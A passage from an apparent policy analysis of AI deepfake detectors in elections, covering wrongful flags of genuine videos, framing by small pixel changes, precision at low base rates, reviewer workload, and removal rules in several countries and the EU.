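These results are reassuring about a politician's denial of a genuine video, but participants saw no detector score supporting the denial. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a flag that seemed to come from the platform weakened the effect of a genuine video. A politician's denial might therefore work better alongside a wrong flag, although neither experiment tested the two together.

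A wrong flag would also have been easy to find. In the month of the window video, the six free AI models that Lin and colleagues tested flagged between 63% and 100% of genuine political videos. A politician's supporters need only one tool that gives the result they want, and they can ignore the others.

Schiff and colleagues list cases in which denials alone had consequences. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to trigger an unsuccessful military coup. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend, the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence as fake, though people don't always look for fact-checks or trust them.

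### Framing

The wrong flags described so far were accidental, but someone can also alter genuine footage on purpose to get it flagged, which is called framing. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested how small the alteration could be and still trigger a flag. They changed each pixel's brightness by at most one, two or four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They also reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 5% of the genuine CivicBench clips before any alteration.

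| Share of genuine clips flagged after framing | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe, D3 and STREAM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM-MV | 76.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| MV-MobileNet | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Shahjahan and colleagues' method | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Mavali and colleagues' method, three encoders | 5–26% | 5–54% | 10–88% |
| Tau-Anchor | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

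After a change of one step, which is too small for viewers to notice, four of the six published detectors flagged nearly every clip. Tau-Anchor, which Cakiroglu and colleagues trained on altered clips, flagged 8% of its test clips before they were altered and 14% after a change of two steps. The starting figure is above 5% because the sample overrepresented legislatures, where Tau-Anchor makes the most errors. The same detector trained with a standard method for resisting attacks did about as well.

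The samples were small, with 185 clips for Tau-Anchor and 69 for most of the other detectors, but the official statements in DF26 gave a similar result. A one-step change made four of the six published detectors flag every genuine statement, while the share flagged by Tau-Anchor rose from 10% to 14%.

A detector that its developer describes as resistant to attacks may still flag framed genuine clips. Shahjahan and colleagues built their method to resist attacks, but it flagged 91% of framed clips. The version of Mavali and colleagues' method that was hardest to frame caught only 18% of the fakes at the same threshold. A platform therefore needs separate test results for hidden fakes and for framed genuine clips.

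These are close to worst-case results, because the attackers in the tests knew exactly how each detector worked. Keeping a detector's workings secret makes framing harder but does not rule it out. Processing by the platform can also limit framing. After clips were converted to low resolution, framing caused Tau-Anchor to flag no more genuine clips than the conversion alone did.

Framing alters only a copy, so the original can still pass. The danger is in how a removal system treats other copies. Suppose someone who opposes the bus depot candidate's critics uploads an altered version of the voter's clip, and the platform flags it. If the platform then removes every matching video, it would also remove the voter's unaltered recording. Scoring each copy separately would avoid that, but the uploader could still circulate a screenshot of the flag.

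### What removal adds

A label leaves the content up, so people can judge it for themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment gives a rough idea of how much that matters. About 90% of participants relied on the official's confession when they heard it without a warning, and 66% did when it carried a false warning. In another group, the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words in the real recording, and only 10.4% (5 of 48) judged the official guilty because of the video. Removing a clip would leave people who had not yet seen it in roughly the position of this last group, unless they heard about it elsewhere.

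A wrongly removed clip can lose views permanently, even if an appeal restores it. Suppose interest in a clip halves every 12 hours, the platform removes it after 6 hours, and an appeal restores it two days later. If interest keeps fading while the clip is down, it loses about two thirds of the views it would have had. Reposts or news of the removal could revive interest, but a clip restored after polling day returns too late to inform votes in that election.

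Careful checks can take days, even when the video shows a prime minister. Tuquero published evidence for the café video two days after Netanyahu posted it, and Chowdhury published the expert teams' verdict five days after he posted it. The voter in the bus depot case has four days before the election, and probably no fact-checkers or forensic teams are working on the clip. WITNESS found in the Myanmar case that journalists and civil society groups had no way to reach experts quickly, and it recommended a standing group to handle such disputes.

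Self-censorship is harder to observe because a post that someone decides not to publish leaves no public trace. People who expect a platform to remove a dim phone video, or to penalize their account for it, may not upload one. That incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people stay silent.

There is some evidence that fear of disbelief creates extra work. Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now verify genuine conflict footage before anyone challenges it, because they expect people to say it is AI-generated. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, says of the cost in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) that "not everyone can afford doing it". A volunteer who films a town meeting may have only the compressed copy that the detector flagged, without the original files that a national campaign can keep or the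 forensic analysis it can pay for.

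## How many genuine posts would be wrongly flagged during an election campaign?

If one video in a thousand were AI-generated, a detector that flags 12% of genuine clips, about the rate Cakiroglu and colleagues measured on official political footage, would wrongly flag nearly 120,000 of every million videos it screened. More than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A false positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the wrong flags to about 100 per million videos, but no detector tested on political video has come near that rate while still catching most fakes.

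### One million videos

Suppose a platform screens a million campaign videos, of which 1,000 are AI-generated, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector catches 80% of these, or 800, and misses 200. At a false positive rate of 12%, it also wrongly flags 119,880 of the 999,000 genuine videos. Of the 120,680 flagged videos, 800 are AI-generated, a precision of 0.7%.

| False positive rate | Genuine videos flagged | Fakes caught | Precision |
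|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 119,880 | 800 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 800 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 800 | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 800 | 88.9% |

The lower rows overstate precision, because a stricter threshold also misses more fakes. If the detector caught only 30% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be 23%.

For a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, the general formula is:

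precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The term πd is the share of all videos that are both AI-generated and flagged, and (1 − π)f is the share that are both genuine and flagged. When fakes are rare, dividing f by ten improves precision about as much as multiplying π by ten. The next table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| Base rate | Precision at 12% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
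| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 44.5% | 88.9% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 44.7% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| 6% | 29.9% | 83.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 69.0% | 96.4% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

When a larger share of videos are fake, each flag is more likely to be correct, but the detector flags almost as many genuine videos. If 10,000 of the million videos are fake instead of 1,000, a detector with a 12% false positive rate still flags 118,800 genuine ones.

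### How much campaign material is AI-generated?

Nobody seems to have published the share of campaign videos that are AI-generated. Researchers have counted AI-generated images, but they used detectors, so their counts include the detectors' errors. If a detector flags a share d of AI-generated images and a share f of genuine ones, then the share it flags overall is F = πd + (1 − π)f, where π is the true share of images that are AI-generated. Solving for π gives π = (F − f) / (d − f).

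*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* has the best data for this correction. It covers 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, collected between April 24 and 29, 2025, around the vote on April 28. Its detector flagged 5.9% of them. On 1,220 hand-checked images from the same platforms, the detector flagged 0.8% of the genuine ones and 77.9% of the fakes. Correcting for both error rates puts the share of AI images at about 6.6%.

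The same figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1,400 genuine images in six days. The 0.8% rate is based on about eight errors, so the real number could be from roughly 600 to 2,600. Some flagged images were only logo edits or overlays, which a platform might not want to count as fakes.

If the detector's error rates were the same on every platform, about 9% of its flags on X were wrong, compared with about 36% on Bluesky. The whole difference comes from AI images being about five times as common on X as on Bluesky.

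Estimates for the United States are less certain. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify images in posts about the presidential election from July to September 2024. It labeled 12.33% of them AI-generated. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, a human check of 2,000 images found a false positive rate of 6.5% and a miss rate of 1.6%. Correcting for those errors lowers the estimated share of AI images to about 6.3%. If the 6.5% instead means the share of flags that were wrong, the estimate stays near 12%.

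Chen and colleagues also ran a text detector on 24.7 million posts, and it flagged 1.37% of them, or about 340,000. The detector had an F1 of 0.96 in testing. If its errors there were split evenly between human and AI texts, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts. Its false positive rate on the election posts must have been lower, because it flagged only 1.37% of them. But most of the 340,000 flags could still have been wrong.

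Gueorguieva and colleagues' detector flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images from US campaigns. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it flagged about 10% of the genuine ones and about two thirds of the AI ones. Correcting the 6.1% for those error rates gives a negative share of AI images, which is impossible, so the detector must have wrongly flagged genuine images less often in the campaign set than in the test. The true share of AI images could be anything from zero to about 9%.

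*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) found far fewer AI images in private groups. The researchers collected 2.1 million images that 3,547 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from WhatsApp between March and July 2024, around the general election. Two AI models screened a random tenth of the images, and experts checked the ones the models flagged.

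| Images | Flagged or confirmed as AI | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| X, Canadian election, 2025 | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Reddit, Canadian election, 2025 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Bluesky, Canadian election, 2025 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| X, US election, 2024 | 12.3% | 6% to 12% |
| US campaigns, 2023–25 | 6.1% | 0% to 9% |
| WhatsApp groups, Uttar Pradesh, 2024 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

These shares include greetings, art and jokes. In Uttar Pradesh, only 3.7% of the AI images were explicitly political, or about 0.04% of all images. The 0.1% base rate assumed for the million videos is therefore low for all AI-generated material, but may be high for AI-generated political material.

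The base rate also depends on which posts a platform checks. In the Canadian data, the flagged images drew only 0.5% of views on X, so a platform that screened only its most viewed posts would probably find a smaller share of fakes. The base rate is much higher among material that people have already questioned. At a base rate of 25%, close to the share Full Fact reports for its own checks, about 69% of flags would be correct even with a 12% false positive rate.

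Screening only reported videos would therefore sharply cut the number of wrong flags, because the detector would check far fewer genuine videos. But a genuine video that someone reports would have at least as high a risk of a false flag as before. Supporters of the bus depot candidate, for example, could report the voter's clip to get it screened.

Polls can't supply a base rate either. Cooke (2026) reports that 30% of voters in a poll for the think tank Demos, equivalent to about 16.5 million adults, said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated item about a candidate or politician before the UK's May 2026 elections. But millions of people can see the same clip, and some respondents may have mistaken genuine footage for a fake.

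### The Electoral Commission's pilot

The UK's election regulator, the Electoral Commission, tried a detection system during the same elections. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports the results as the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described them on a panel in October. The system analyzed about three million posts and flagged 147 items. Human reviewers found ten of these "really quite misleading", and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police.

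About 7% of the flags therefore led to action, close to the 7.4% precision in the million-video example at a false positive rate of 1%. The match is a coincidence, because precision counts every flagged AI-generated item as correct, while the Commission counted only items misleading enough to refer. The other 137 flagged items may have included labeled parodies and obvious fakes, as well as genuine recordings.

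A deepfake detector probably did not score all three million posts either. At a false positive rate of 12%, it would have flagged about 360,000. The Electoral Commission announced at the launch that the system would look for audio and video that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates. Software probably discarded text posts and irrelevant clips before any detector ran. If all 137 remaining items were genuine, the detector could have scored only about 1,100 genuine clips at a false positive rate of 12%, or about 13,700 at 1%.

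The system as a whole wrongly flagged at most 137 of three million posts, or 0.005%. That is lower than any rate in the million-video table, but nobody, including Rangarajan, has reported how many deepfakes the system missed.

The Commission ran the pilot from April to June to allow time for evaluation and promised to share its findings after the May elections. No written evaluation appears to be public yet. In April, Eichler (2026, *Fighting the Fakes*) asked how the Commission would measure success, and Rangarajan cited quick action on false information rather than error rates. Sorting the 137 into genuine, AI-made but harmless, and undecided would give a precision figure from a real election, which no other public body seems to have published.

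### What platforms report about wrongful removals

Platforms publish error figures for all their rules together. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, less than 0.1% wrongly removed in the third quarter of 2025, but as a share of all content rather than of enforcement actions.

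Both figures can be true because Meta took down less than 1% of what people posted in the same quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If it removed 1% of all posts and 0.1% of all posts were wrongly removed, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

Even a false positive rate below 0.1% affects many people on platforms that handle hundreds of billions of posts a quarter. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter, or roughly 570,000 a day combined. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a short time the next quarter. A quarterly average would hide the damage from a similar bug in the last week of a campaign.

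TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them by automated means, and reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8% of all removals, IT-Online reports. In the second quarter it removed 188.3 million and reinstated about 6.3 million, or 3.3%, after successful appeals, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The reinstated share probably understates TikTok's mistakes, because many people never appeal and some appeals fail. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which one of its fact-checkers explained how to avoid misinformation about the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed the video for "violent and criminal behaviour" and rejected Full Fact's appeal.

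None of these rates is specific to AI-generated media or to elections. The closest figure is in Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*, which reports that 2.1% of the videos TikTok removed in the first quarter were edited media or AI-generated content. That is about 3.9 million videos. If TikTok reversed those removals at its overall rate, it restored about 185,000 of them. The actual number could be much higher or lower, since cloned voices are usually harder for moderators to recognize than nudity.

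Upload volume is a bigger obstacle to automatic removal. People posted more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok in the second quarter. If TikTok ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate on all of them and removed whatever it flagged, it would take down about 420 million genuine videos a quarter, more than twice as many as it now removes for all reasons combined.

### Why a second detector helps less than expected

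One way to reduce wrong flags is to act only on videos that two detectors both flag. If each detector flags 12% of genuine videos and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of genuine videos. Wrong flags in the million-video example would then fall from 119,880 to about 14,400.

Detectors' errors are rarely independent, because many developers train on similar data and the same features of a recording can confuse several tools. Most of the published video detectors did worst on State Department briefings, and the text detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged many of the same essays.

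If two detectors each have a false positive rate of f, the chance that both flag a genuine video is f² + ρf(1 − f), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With false positive rates of 12% and a moderate correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, both detectors would flag 4.6% of genuine videos, or about 46,000 in a million.

The shortfall is worse for good detectors. If two detectors each flag 1% of genuine videos and their errors are independent, both would flag 0.01%, or about 100 videos in the example. At a correlation of 0.3, both would flag 0.31%, or about 3,070. Requiring agreement also means missing more fakes. If each detector catches 80% of the fakes and their misses are independent, both catch only 64%.

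In Chauchard and Garimella's WhatsApp study, Google's Gemma 3 screened about 210,000 images, and GPT-4o checked those it flagged. Experts then reviewed the 3,158 images still flagged. The study's rounded figures imply that the experts confirmed about 1,470 as AI-generated, slightly less than half. Both models had wrongly flagged the other 1,700 or so, roughly 0.8% of the images that were not AI-generated.

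Correlated errors also limit how much a second detector can help with appeals. If both detectors have a 12% false positive rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second would also flag about 38% of the genuine posts the first one flagged, compared with 12% if their errors were independent. A second check is more useful when it relies on different evidence, such as the original camera file, other footage of the same event or a person who was there.

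### Hours of human review

Reviewers can't tell in advance which flags are wrong, so they have to check all of them, including the 800 correct ones. Five minutes might be enough to watch a short clip and look at the account that posted it. Full Fact's written evidence to the UK parliament gives a rough guide to how long a careful check takes. The charity spent more than 450 hours monitoring the 2024 general election campaign and produced about 217 verdicts, or about two hours per verdict. Research and writing may have taken more time.

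| False positive rate | Flags to review | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120,680 | 10,057 | 241,360 |
| 1% | 10,790 | 899 | 21,580 |
| 0.1% | 1,799 | 150 | 3,598 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 75 | 1,800 |

In a four-week campaign, one full-time reviewer works about 160 hours. At a false positive rate of 12%, quick checks would need 63 reviewers and careful checks about 1,500. At 0.1%, one reviewer could do all the quick checks, but the careful ones would need 23. For each fake caught, quick checks would take about 12.6 hours at the 12% rate and 11 minutes at 0.1%.

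Reviewing the Electoral Commission's 147 flags would have taken about 12 hours with quick checks or 300 hours with careful ones, so a small team could manage the pilot. But if TikTok ran a detector with a false positive rate of only 0.01% on every upload, it would wrongly flag about 4.2 million genuine videos a quarter. Checking each one for five minutes would take about 680 full-time reviewers.

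Flagged videos also need fast review. The Commission wants to notify candidates within three hours of a deepfake's appearance because a clip takes roughly that long to go viral. To keep up with the million-video example at a 12% false positive rate, a platform would need about 15 people on duty around the clock for four weeks, making quick checks, even if the flags arrived at a steady pace. If uploads rise as the vote approaches, a team of that size would have its longest backlog in the final days, and a genuine clip posted then could still be waiting for review when the polls close.

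## What do election rules on removing synthetic media ask of detection?

The main election rules in South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, India, Brazil and the European Union set no maximum false positive rate for detectors. Of these, only EU law requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated tools. Several of the rules set removal deadlines, some as short as two or three hours, which leave little time to check a flag.

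| Place | Material covered | Who decides | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Realistic AI media used to campaign in the 90 days before a vote | Election commission | Without delay after a request |
| United Kingdom | No specific ban | Police and courts; platforms under their own rules | None |
| Singapore | Realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising | Returning Officer, who runs the election | Set in each order |
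| India | Unlawful or unlabeled synthetic media, all year | Courts, government and platforms | Three hours after an order, two after some complaints |
| Brazil | Deepfakes of candidates, and nearly all new AI media of them around polling day | Electoral judges and platforms | Immediate in the most serious cases |
| European Union | AI output without a mark or disclosure | Regulators; platforms under their own rules | None |

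### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea depends most heavily on detection software. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has banned campaigning in the 90 days before a vote with AI-made sound, images or video that is hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, Digital Today reports. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns can use such material if they label it "AI-generated".

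The ban covers supportive posts as well as attacks. The legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported that the National Election Commission warned voters before the June 2025 presidential election that posting a cloned voice or AI image of a candidate they supported could be a crime. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) that people often complain about the removal of posts "simply made out of fan support".

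Lawmakers at first leaned toward allowing AI material with a label. They changed course after Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. Under a blanket ban, officials don't have to judge whether a clip deceives anyone, but their decision depends much more on whether AI made it. Because genuine footage of a candidate always looks real, a genuine clip posted to help or hurt a candidate will appear to meet every condition of the ban if a detector wrongly flags it.

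The commission described its procedure in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025). Staff first watch and listen to a video. If they can't tell whether it is real, they run a detector called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with a state-backed electronics institute, and compare its verdict with those of other models. AI experts then make a judgment.

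This order keeps obvious cases away from the software, so it can wrongly flag fewer genuine clips. But the remaining clips are the ones that confused people, and detectors also do badly on disputed political video. Checking the result with other models helps only to a limited extent, since different detectors often make the same mistakes. In May 2026 an official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission was "increasingly dependent" on the program, because many AI videos look real to the naked eye.

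The commission has called Aegis highly accurate without giving a figure. The government has published figures for another detector, which the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service introduced for the June 2026 local elections. Ahn (2026) reports in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* that this detector is about 92% accurate. Digital Today adds that a single model's accuracy had improved from 76% to 92%, and that combining the five best models from a public competition raised accuracy to 97%.

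None of these figures is a false positive rate. If half of the test items were genuine, an accuracy of 92% could mean a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 16%, depending on how many fakes the detector missed. At 97%, the range would be 0% to 6%. If only a tenth of the test items were genuine, a detector could be 92% accurate while flagging 80% of the genuine ones. The ministry would have to publish the test's mix of genuine and fake items, and the errors on each, before anyone could estimate how likely a genuine clip is to be flagged.

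### Ten thousand removal requests

The number of AI election items that Korean authorities acted on rose from 388 in the 2024 parliamentary election to 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election. In 2026, the election commission had requested the removal of 8,832 posts by May 20, two weeks before the local elections. By May 28 the total had passed 10,300, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The commission therefore made an average of more than 180 new requests a day between those dates.

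The commission does not appear to have published how many of these posts were genuine, or how many Aegis judged. If 1% of the 2025 requests had been mistaken, about 105 genuine posts would have been affected.

Few cases go beyond a removal request. By May 20, 2026, the authorities had issued two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, compared with 8,832 removal requests. A criminal court would examine the evidence that a clip was synthetic, but for almost all of these posts the commission's assessment was final unless someone objected.

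The clearest criminal case needed little detection. In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become a district mayor in Ulsan, posted a fake news report claiming that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. The commission reported him to the police, and he later withdrew. AI had generated the anchor's face and voice, but anyone could have checked the claim with TIME.

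Platforms comply with most removal requests. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that the authorities found 251,379 illegal online election posts of all kinds across four elections from 2022 to 2025. About 4% of them (11,105) were still online despite removal requests, mostly on foreign platforms. Jung, an opposition lawmaker, presented this as weak enforcement. It also means that if the commission misjudges a genuine post, the post will probably be removed.

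The Act requires website operators to act on a request without delay. The operator or the person who posted the material can object within three days, but only to the commission that made the request. The courts are much slower. On April 13, 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, a regional election commission asked the operator of a women's online community to delete three posts, which were not deepfakes. The operator sued and lost on appeal. In December 2025, five years and eight months after the request, the Supreme Court of Korea overturned that ruling and sent the case back to the lower court (2023두39601).

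The deepfake ban also faces a constitutional complaint, which the digital rights group Open Net Korea filed on October 1, 2025, according to its *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025). The ban still applied to the 2026 local elections, starting on March 5, according to a casebook the National Election Commission published that month.

### Why British ministers rejected a ban

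The British government rejected calls to ban AI deepfakes of politicians because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is AI-made, Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. The decision came on November 30, 2026, during a House of Lords debate on the Representation of the People Bill.

Peers had cited two fakes from October 2025. One showed Catherine Connolly, then a candidate for the Irish presidency, withdrawing from the race. The other showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman went to the police, who said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

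The ministers' argument is strong against a ban that platforms would enforce by scanning every upload, because even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many genuine videos. It is weaker against a ban that police enforce after a complaint, because investigators would not have to rely on a detector's score. Freeman knew whether he had defected, and both parties could confirm it. Investigators could also look for the original file or the account that first posted the clip.

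But a politician's denial isn't enough to show that a clip is fake. If the bus depot candidate reported the voter's genuine clip as a deepfake, the candidate's word would be the only evidence against it. Any law that acts on such complaints therefore needs a way to deal with false ones.

Existing British law offers little help against political deepfakes. Mortimer reports that the Online Safety Act, which regulates platforms, probably covers only sexual deepfakes of politicians, and that suing for defamation would be expensive and the accounts responsible are often anonymous. A 1983 law makes it a crime to publish certain false statements about a candidate's character or conduct, but Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* warns that it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a statement. Full Fact wants Parliament to settle this, protect satire, and require campaigners to mark any material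 in which they have digitally altered a politician's voice or image. Campaigners would know what they had altered, so honest ones could comply without a detector.

The Electoral Commission wants stronger removal powers, but for now it can only refer content to the police or ask platforms to remove it. *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections* (Eichler, 2026) reports that in the pilot for the May 2026 elections, a human analyst had to review each flag before the Commission acted. Human review protects genuine clips better than automatic removal would. The platform decides whether to remove a clip, so anyone who objects has to use the platform's complaints process.

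The Commission also limits what it looks for. At the panel Ball reported on, its chief executive, Rangarajan, said the Commission should not referee disputes between candidates and should concentrate on fakes that could disrupt the election itself, such as the one of Connolly. Officials can often disprove the claims in such fakes from their own records, because they know who is on the ballot and when people can vote. Rangarajan also doubted that the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale.

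### Singapore and the candidate's word

Singapore's 2024 law shows one way to handle false denials. From the start of an election until the polls close, it bans online election advertising that uses digitally made or altered media to show a candidate saying or doing something that did not happen, if it is realistic enough that some people would reasonably believe it. As in South Korea, the ban applies whether the fake helps or hurts the candidate. The law first applied to a general election in May 2025.

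A candidate can ask the Returning Officer to review a clip, but has to declare whether it is genuine. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined or lose a seat in parliament. After reviewing the clip, the officer can order people or platforms to take it down. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, while anyone else can face up to a year in prison.

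A declaration gives the officer evidence that no detector can provide, and the penalty discourages politicians from calling real footage fake. But candidates may honestly misremember a remark made at a crowded meeting, and the threat of losing a seat matters much less to someone who expects to lose the election. The officer still has to decide whom to believe, and the law sets no accuracy standard for any software used to help.

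### India's two- and three-hour deadlines

India's rules apply year-round and set the tightest deadlines. Since February 20, 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. If a person complains about a post that impersonates them, including with morphed images, the platform has two hours, down from 24. A politician can therefore trigger the two-hour deadline by filing a complaint. Platforms that miss the deadlines risk losing their protection from liability for what users post.

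The rules also require clear labels on synthetic media that people could mistake for a real person or event. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to check the answer. That requires some form of detection, but the rules set no standard for its accuracy. If a user correctly declares a clip genuine and the detector flags it as synthetic, the platform has a legal reason to rely on the detector.

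One careful fact-check takes about two hours, and experts needed days to check the Netanyahu café video. A platform with a two-hour deadline therefore has a strong incentive to remove content before checking it. Users can complain to the platform, which has seven days to respond, and then appeal to a government-appointed committee, which aims to decide within 30 days. In the last week of a campaign, both steps could easily end after the vote.

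### Brazil's closing window

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the rules for each election and hears disputes about them. Since 2024 it has banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted agreed, and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. For the October 2026 election, the court added a ban that runs from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that period, no one may publish new AI content that shows candidates or other public figures, even with a label.

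Judges normally decide what platforms must remove, and their orders usually allow at least 24 hours. But during the campaign, platforms can be held liable if they don't immediately remove certain high-risk content, including AI-made material that breaks the labeling rules, even without an order. In those cases the decision falls to a company that may have only a detector's score, rather than to a judge who can hear both sides.

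The decision is simpler during the three-day closing window because nobody has to judge whether a labeled clip misleads voters. An error would also do more harm. A false positive on a genuine clip would make a lawful post look like a banned one, and the person who posted it would have almost no time to prove otherwise.

### Exemptions that detectors can't apply

Most of these rules exempt light AI edits. India excludes routine changes such as color correction, noise reduction and compression, provided they don't alter the meaning. Brazil doesn't require labels on edits that only improve picture or sound quality, and Singapore's ban excludes cosmetic changes. Japan will require labels on AI-made or AI-altered images and video in online election material from March 1, 2027. According to a summary by its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the requirement exempts minor alterations,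 as well as drawings and animations that nobody would mistake for real footage.

These exemptions match what voters care about, but current detectors can't apply them because they often flag retouched photos and recordings cleaned with AI. A platform that treated every flag as a breach would remove or label many posts that the law explicitly allows. To avoid this, it would need a person to check what the edit changed in each flagged item.

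### The European Union's rules on marks and complaints

EU law doesn't require platforms to remove political deepfakes merely for being deepfakes. The AI Act instead requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way, with an exemption for tools that only assist with standard editing. This duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but a political agreement reached that May gave companies until December 2 to comply for generators already on the market. Users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for satire a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

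Checking for these marks, such as SynthID, should produce fewer false positives than running a classifier. The Act requires marking methods to be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" but sets no error rate. Many AI-made clips will still carry no mark, so platforms will be tempted to run classifiers as well.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, gives speakers the strongest protection of any law in these places. A platform that removes, demotes or restricts a post must tell the person why, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. The person then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform can't leave to software alone. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days. Only a fast internal complaint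 would help the voter with the bus depot clip and four days to go.

The DSA also makes platforms publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. This comes closer to requiring a false positive rate than any other rule described here. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and a platform can combine spam, nudity and synthetic media in one figure. Voters would learn much more from a separate rate for genuine political posts flagged as AI-generated.

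The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections. The DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, and the European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend them. A platform can meet this duty by labeling flagged clips and leaving them up.

### What platforms do with a flag

The large platforms mostly label posts that show signs of AI, and remove them only if they break another rule. Meta adds an "AI info" label when a file carries a recognized AI marker or the uploader says AI was involved. In July 2024 it stopped removing videos solely for being manipulated. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers can also rate a post as altered, and Meta then shows it to fewer people. Meta generally does not send politicians' own posts to fact-checkers.

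TikTok also labels files that carry Content Credentials, which are signed editing records. It goes further than Meta by removing realistic AI media that misleads people about matters of public importance or falsely shows public figures endorsing something. X can label posts that break its rules on deceptive media, reduce their reach or remove them.

YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic AI content and sometimes adds a label itself. It also searches for likenesses of people who sign up, and in March 2026 it extended this tool to a test group of officials, candidates and journalists. After a match, the person depicted has to request removal, and YouTube then considers factors such as whether the video is parody. The software only finds faces and people make the judgment, but it will also bring up genuine clips that a candidate would like removed.

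The best documented mistake came in 2024, when Meta labeled photographers' own pictures "Made with AI" but left them up. The cause appears to have been metadata from editing software. Meta soon changed the wording to "AI info". For files that AI had only edited, it later moved the label into a menu, where fewer people would see it.

There appears to be no public case of a platform removing genuine political footage because a detector flagged it. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because TikTok's and Meta's published figures don't count such removals separately, and a user who receives a general notice about misleading media may never learn that a detector was involved.

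## What error rate would be acceptable if a flag led to removal?

If a platform automatically removed every video its detector flagged, the false positive rate would have to stay below about 0.008%, or one genuine video in 12,500, for the removals to do more good than harm. That figure assumes that one video in a thousand is AI-generated, that the detector catches 80% of those, and that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed fake. For a queue of reported posts in which a fifth are AI-generated, the limit rises to 2%. The published detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested flagged 11% to 15% of genuine political clips, which is above both limits.

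### Where the limit comes from

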